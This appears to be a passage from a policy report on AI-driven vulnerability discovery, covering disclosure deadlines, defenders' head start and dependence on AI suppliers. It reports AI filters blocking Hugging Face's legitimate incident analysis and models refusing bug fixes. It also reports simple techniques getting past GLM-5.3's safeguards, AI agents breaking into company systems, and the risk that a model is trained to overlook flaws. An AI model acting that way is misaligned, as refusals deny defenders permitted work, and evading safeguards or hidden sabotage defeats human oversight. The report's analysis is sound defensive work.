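That second danger has grown, and on 16 November Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reported that finders were rediscovering one another's flaws more often. A 90-day wait depended on flaws staying private for months, which the company no longer expects. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 45 days for any other. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full technical details.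 It will also publish serious flaws that are already past the old deadline, after giving their maintainers 30 more days.

Some flaws will probably become public in early 2027 with no patch. Users could protect themselves, for example by disconnecting the affected program, but attackers would read the same report. Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround where it can, agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, and negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. The shorter deadline is defensible when the report comes with a working patch, but without one it gives volunteers a third of the time to do the same job.

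In October, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Anthropic has a strong incentive to present its programme favourably, so this admission is more persuasive than its counts of discoveries.

### Have there been fewer attacks?

VulnCheck, which lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, has the best independent data on attacks. By November, its list included two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that attackers have little use for the flaws and that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

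He may be right, but a successful programme would produce the same result. If maintainers patch a flaw before any attacker learns of it, the flaw never appears on a list of exploited flaws. Attackers also use only a small minority of published vulnerabilities and often have easier options, such as the badly configured devices in American water systems.

A better test would compare software that a model had searched with similar software that it had not, but nobody has published one. Epoch AI came closest when it counted serious CVEs at 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview or similar tools. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This rise in discoveries doesn't depend on Anthropic's own figures. But the organisations also began spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone, and an older model with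 the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

It is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than other models at finding flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Mozilla's comparison of two models doesn't settle the question either, unless Mozilla spent as much effort on Firefox 148 as on Firefox 150. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain.

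Glasswing's growth offers a rough natural experiment. About 50 organisations had the model from April, and about 150 more joined in June. If early access prevents attacks, attackers should have exploited fewer new flaws in the first group's products than in the second group's during the following months. Anthropic first chose some of the most skilled software makers in the world, so a researcher would have to account for each company's record before April. Anthropic could make the study possible by publishing the members' names and the dates they joined.

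It would also help to measure how soon patches arrive relative to exploits. Mandiant estimated in March that patches arrived on average seven days after exploits. That estimate covers the period before Mythos Preview, so it could serve as a baseline. If the programmes work, later estimates should show patches arriving before exploits more often. Organisations also take time to install patches. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the credit-rating company Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

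The only attack Anthropic says a partner stopped with Mythos Preview is the $1.5 million bank fraud, which did not involve a software flaw.

### Would attackers have found these flaws anyway?

The flaw in OpenBSD was in public code for 27 years, and there is no record of anyone exploiting it. Before 2026, fixing it would have made very little difference to anyone's safety. The case for fixing it now is that attackers will soon have models that can find it too.

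The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger support this argument. In early September, VulnCheck counted two. By November there were 1,654, more than a fifth of all entries. The model may have reported some flaws twice. But Garrity had warned in September that other people would find flaws that were left waiting, and Anthropic's account of more frequent rediscovery is consistent with his warning. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has run a similar search with its own model, GLM-5.3. It reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

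If several models find the same flaws, each repair removes something an attacker could well have found, and a flaw that is known but unpatched is more dangerous than it used to be. Anthropic's defence of Glasswing and VulnCheck's criticism of it therefore both imply that the flaws described in the thousands of reports maintainers have not yet acted on have become more dangerous.

### How long did the head start last?

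Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes defenders' head start from Glasswing as "a window of time". In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or December 2026 at the earliest.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and had published its parameters by early September, about five months after Glasswing began. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. In one test of exploit-writing, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410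 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, a web-hosting company's blog article (Blanco, 2026).

Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind the leading closed models. Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, combines many tests into one index and finds that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is early 2026, shortly before Mythos Preview.

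So the head start lasted about five months for writing exploits and somewhat longer for carrying out a whole attack. In AISI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three ranges about five months after Mythos 5 was released, which suggests a similar lead. The lead was shorter against attackers who used American models, because Anthropic began selling a safeguarded version of the same class of model to the public after two months, and anyone who got past its safeguards would have had much the same abilities.

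Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within about six weeks of Glasswing's launch, but five months was far too little time for open-source software as a whole. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in the ledger on 8 September, when GLM-5.3 was already available to download. By then Anthropic had listed 26,153 suspected flaws and reported fewer than a tenth of them to maintainers. The ledger probably misses some fixes, but even three times as many would be a small fraction of the suspected flaws.

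The end of the head start has not so far brought an obvious wave of attacks. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco takes this observation from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is only mildly reassuring, because victims seldom learn which model an attacker used and a careful spy may stay hidden for much longer than a month.

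Each stronger model also gives defenders a new head start, and faster repairs would let them use more of it. From January, Anthropic will normally publish the full details of a serious flaw 60 days after reporting it, down from 135. That leaves owners two or three months to install the patch before an attacker can download a model as good as the one that found the flaw. A browser that updates itself needs only a few days. But many other systems stay unpatched for months or years, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out, so a faster patch from the maintainer makes little difference to their owners.

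## What are the risks of relying on a few suppliers, and what reduces them?

A defender that relies on one company's model can lose access to it, or find that it no longer performs the tasks the defender needs. This does the most harm when the work is urgent, such as investigating a break-in.

### Losing the model when it matters

A government can order the supplier to stop, as Washington did in June 2026. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was another reminder that an American supplier's customers can suffer from disputes they have no part in. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run across borders. It argues that foreign customers learned from the order to treat dependence on American AI as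 a risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls, and Z.ai must have been preparing its release long before the order, but the company clearly saw the order as a selling point for its model.

A supplier's safeguards can also make a model useless for one task while it works normally for everything else. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. Its security team wanted a model to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

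The team ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers instead, and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. The attack data, which included references to stolen passwords and keys, stayed within the company. Hugging Face doesn't object to safeguards as such, but it advises other defenders to choose and vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves.

Vetted access might also have solved the problem, since Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers this kind of work. But the intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's clusters in a single weekend, so a company that applies during an attack may hear back too late. Approval also doesn't always reduce refusals, as OpenAI's Blue members have found with the company's newest models.

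Suppliers can also change their terms and prices, as October's dispute over OpenAI's use of session data showed. Price matters most to operators who begin with free credits. At OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-6 Cyber, a monthly search that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would cost $3,000, or $36,000 a year. A small utility that relies on free credits for its searches will have to find that money or stop searching when the credits run out.

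Ordinary outages are another risk. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If a defender has two such services and they fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But they may fail together, because both may run in the same cloud provider's data centres. One supplier's mistake can also stop thousands of organisations on the same morning, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

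A shortage of computing power could have a similar effect. When a serious flaw in popular software becomes public, security teams everywhere will want to search their systems for it on the same day, and a supplier that runs short has to decide who waits. Customers who have paid to reserve capacity will presumably go first, so community banks and town waterworks would wait longest.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

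A break-in at a supplier can put its customers at risk even if the service keeps running. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into Anthropic's systems. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral months earlier.

Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's systems through third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The agents were working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Nobody has publicly named the software or the flaws.

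Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral got into a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or the models' parameters. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports the company's claim that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the business tools. Anthropic said its monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

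Customers were slightly affected. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records. Anthropic switched off the affected software until its suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral's draft report called it a wake-up call for every American company, since weaknesses in common business software could compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in their own version, because Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies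 and the US government, and Anthropic asks banks and governments to trust it with their secrets.

Alex Stamos, by then head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft for *The Washington Post*. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. In his view, connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge risk for everybody, but Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. His assessment seems fair. The intrusion shows that a defender who vets an AI company has vetted only some of the suppliers it depends on, because the AI company has suppliers of its own. It doesn't show that a thief could have taken Mythos or a bank's list of flaws, but even a list of contacts would help a criminal write convincing emails to the people who hold the accounts.

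Suppliers can also keep fewer records, which leaves less for thieves to steal. In September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. But with fewer records, a supplier's staff will have less evidence for judging whether an unusual session was an honest test or a hijacked account.

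### A store of unpatched flaws

The AI companies also hold confidential information about flaws in software that their customers didn't write. Anthropic alone has records of thousands of reported flaws that maintainers haven't fixed, and of tens of thousands of suspected flaws that nobody has checked. A thief who copied these records would have a list of weak points in hundreds of projects. There is no public sign that anyone has done so, and the systems that Cathedral reached were of a different kind.

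Such a theft would do less harm if attackers could find the same flaws themselves. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, thinks they often could. Several researchers were sending his security team the same AI-found bugs, which he called "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). According to a warning now in the kernel's documentation, several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day (Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*).

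Even so, a stolen file of confirmed flaws would save a thief a great deal of work, because Anthropic's reviewers had spent months sorting real flaws from false ones and the file would include instructions for reproducing them. The shorter disclosure deadlines that Anthropic will introduce in January should reduce this risk, because the company will keep flaws secret for less time.

### Two tools that miss the same flaws

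Tools that look different can fail in the same places, which creates a dependence that is harder to notice. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and a bank searches it with two tools, each of which misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the second tool misses a fifth of the 200 flaws that the first one missed, so 40 go undetected. If both tools miss the same flaws, all 200 go undetected.

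If both products send the code to the same model and differ mainly in their menus and reports, the second might miss 190 of the 200 flaws that the first missed. The bank would then be paying for two products but still missing 19% of the flaws, only slightly fewer than with one.

Real pairs will usually fall somewhere between these cases. If each tool misses a share *m* of the flaws and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*). With *m* at 20%, the results are:

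| Correlation between misses | Flaws both tools miss | Extra flaws the second tool finds, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 160 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 80 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 40 |
| 0.95 | 19.2% | 8 |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 0 |

Buying from two AI companies doesn't guarantee a low correlation between their tools' errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses the "component-sharing hypothesis", which holds that organisations tend to fail together when they use the same model, or different models trained on the same data. Most large models learn from much the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. If security tools were that similar, adding a second one would reduce the missed flaws only from 20% to about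 16%. But forecasting is a very different task from finding security flaws, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

The most direct evidence on finding flaws comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*. They tested 24 combinations of a model and its supporting software, using each one twice to search for flaws in a real program, a gateway that passes requests to AI models. The flaws weren't public at the time, so the models couldn't have learned them in training.

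The searches found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best model, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%) over its two runs. Thirty-eight flaws (14.3%) were each found by only one of the 24 models. In separate experiments on the same program, the researchers confirmed another 65 security flaws and ordinary bugs that all 48 runs had missed.

So a second model can find many flaws that the best one misses, but some of that gain would also come from running the same model twice. GLM-5.3 found 121 security flaws in an average run and 160 in its two runs together. Across all the models, a second run of the same model raised the total by roughly a tenth to almost a half. To measure what a second supplier adds, a security team should therefore compare it with a second run of its existing tool. The study covered only one program, gave different models different supporting software and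 included no Mythos-class model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Older studies found more overlap. In *QuiLL* (2025), most models recognised largely the same flaws, and on several flaws no model reasoned correctly. *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* (2025) combined models to check programs that handle cryptocurrency. The combination caught some flaws that the best single model missed, but it still did badly on access control mistakes, which were hard for all the models. The case for a second model is weaker still for repairs. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws and found only two that just one model fixed. Those models were mostly small and had one attempt each, so the newest and broadest test deserves more weight for finding flaws. Nobody seems to have repeated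 the patching test with current models.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how much agreement between models counts as too much depends on what one assumes independent models would do. If a flaw is very hard to see, good models from unrelated companies will all miss it, so buying from another company won't help. A human expert or a different method, such as a fuzzer, might find it.

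Hundreds of banks that use the same models to look for flaws can all overlook the same one. The danger is smaller while attackers use those models too, because they will also miss the flaw, but it grows when someone with a different model or unusual skill finds it.

### Staff who can no longer do the work

An organisation can also become dependent on a model because its own staff lose skills. Junior analysts have traditionally learned by reading logs and sorting real alarms from false ones. If a model does all of that work for several years, the organisation may have few people left who can do it when the model is unavailable, or who can tell when the model is wrong.

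The maintainers of curl could reject most of Anthropic's reports because they knew their own code well. A team without that knowledge might have spent weeks fixing things that weren't broken. Little direct evidence exists yet on how quickly security staff lose such skills, but the SANS survey on manual operation suggests that many infrastructure operators have barely enough skill as it is.

### What a second supplier costs

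Using two AI companies reduces dependence on either one, but staff time to check the second tool's alerts is expensive. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, model charges came to between one cent and $2.90 per confirmed security flaw. By contrast, checking one alert costs $600 at the four hours per alert and $150 an hour assumed earlier for a small waterworks. A second tool adds more alerts, many of them duplicates in different words. The share of false security reports in the test also ranged from 5.5% to 34.5%, so a badly chosen second tool could use up more staff time than its extra findings are worth.

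A large bank can absorb this cost, and having two suppliers protects it well against an outage, a price rise or a refusal by one of them. It protects the bank much less well against US government restrictions. For a few days in June, restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI left defenders outside the approved lists without either company's newest model.

A buyer should also ask security vendors which models their products run on. If two vendors' products both rely on Mythos, an Anthropic outage would disrupt both.

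### Open-weight models as a fallback

Defenders who have downloaded a model can keep using it through an outage, a price rise or an export order. Its safeguards don't change suddenly, and a bank can use it to examine secrets without sending them anywhere. Downloading a model is the only remedy that addresses all of these problems at once.

Choosing an open-weight model over a closed one now means giving up less performance than it used to. On AISI's and Epoch AI's tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight models are about five to seven months behind the leading closed ones. The gap may be smaller for finding flaws in source code. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 found more flaws than any closed model, though the test didn't include the strongest closed models.

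Hardware is a bigger obstacle for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each and require a rack of expensive equipment. But a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, small enough to run on a single high-end graphics card, found an average of 96 confirmed security flaws per run in the same test. That was slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol found, and fewer than 9% of Qwen's security reports were false. A hospital group could afford a machine with such a card, but it would also need someone to run it.

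The best open-weight models are nearly all Chinese. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter is only one platform, popular with developers who compare models, so these figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. But in the flaw-finding test, the American alternatives found far fewer security flaws per run than the Chinese model GLM-5.3, which averaged 121. Thinking Machines' Inkling averaged 49.5 and Google's small Gemma model averaged 21.

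Objections to Chinese models mix several concerns. One is that data could reach the Chinese government. This is a serious risk with a service hosted in China, but much less so with a model downloaded to a computer that has no internet connection. Another is that a developer could train a model to overlook certain flaws or write insecure code in certain circumstances. Running the model locally doesn't remove this risk, and nobody can rule it out by inspecting the model's weights. Defenders can reduce it by testing the model on known flaws, having people review every patch, and never giving the model control of a live system.

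A third complaint is about theft. US officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable had much influence on K3. This is a dispute between companies, and settling it would not help a hospital judge whether the model is safe to use.

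The dispute could still deprive American defenders of their fallback. The same article reports that officials floated a ban on Chinese models in government systems, warning letters from financial regulators, and an emergency declaration to restrict transactions. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A downloaded model would keep working, but a bank's lawyers might well tell staff to delete it.

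In response, 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict these models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and it favours safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Just Security proposes making such tests a condition of sale for both American and Chinese models. This requirement would be much better for defenders than a ban, especially if the testers also looked for hidden misbehaviour and published what they found.

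### Contracts and drills

A contract can't override a government order, so no notice period would have given Anthropic's customers more time in June. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised its European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services. That promise is useful, but a court case could take months, and customers would need an alternative in the meantime.

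Contracts work better against the supplier's own decisions. A defender could ask for 90 days' notice before the supplier raises prices or withdraws a model, and for a chance to test new safeguards before they apply to its account. It could also require prompt notice of any breach affecting its session records, and limits on how long the supplier keeps them. Large banks may get such terms, but a rural hospital will probably have to accept the standard ones unless a state government or an industry body negotiates for many hospitals together.

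Rehearsing without AI takes only staff time. A security team could switch the model off for one day each quarter and work through an old incident by hand, then repeat the exercise with the local fallback model. It would learn how much slower it is without its usual model and whether the fallback accepts the logs, and junior staff would get practice. But working by hand is slow. In Hugging Face's case, people without AI would have needed days, and an automated attacker can keep going during that time.

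### Public models and wider access

Some governments want models of their own. In Britain, a group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to build what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission has proposed a law to expand computing capacity for such models. RUSI doubts that plans like these will bring real independence, and the sums involved support that doubt. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion in 2026 alone.

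A government could still own a useful capability without training a frontier model. Its cyber agency could run a well-tested open-weight model on publicly owned computers and let hospitals and utilities use it in an emergency. The main costs would be servers and a few dozen skilled staff. The service would lag the best closed models by some months, and some companies would hesitate to reveal their security flaws to an agency with ties to intelligence services. But Hugging Face, or a smaller company without its own hardware, could have used it that weekend.

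Wider access to the leading American models would reduce the harm from refusals and let more people find and fix the flaws that are now in one company's files. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued in July that there was no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. His argument is reasonable for repairs, but not for everything a Chinese model will do, since some of it helps attackers. Wider access also doesn't reduce dependence, because an outage or an order would hurt far more organisations if 100,000 of them used Mythos instead of 200.

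### The case for staying with a few

There are good reasons to use only a few suppliers. A government can examine three AI companies closely, but not 30. Each additional supplier stores sensitive sessions, has accounts that can be stolen, and brings its own vendors. Cathedral got into Anthropic through a vendor. A small security team that divides its attention between two tools may use both badly. A leading company can also spend more on security than most of its smaller rivals.

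Refusing the best tool also has a drawback that is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the flaws a weaker tool misses. Suppose the best model misses 20% of flaws and a local one misses 35%. A bank that uses only the local model, to stay independent, misses an extra 150 flaws in every 1,000 all year. If it uses the best model and switches to the local one for three weeks a year, about as long as Fable was off in 2026, it misses about 21% on average. On these numbers, the risk of a cutoff justifies keeping a fallback but not giving up the better model.

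But work that can't wait needs a fallback that is already running. If a bank relies on a model to spot intruders, 49 good weeks don't make up for three weeks of missing them. The same is true of incident response, as Hugging Face found.

A small operator, though, may not be able to use even one AI supplier well. RUSI warns that attention to frontier models can distract from basic measures such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. A small waterworks should put those measures in place before it pays for a second model. It can reasonably leave the choice of suppliers to its service provider, provided the contract states what happens when the model becomes unavailable.
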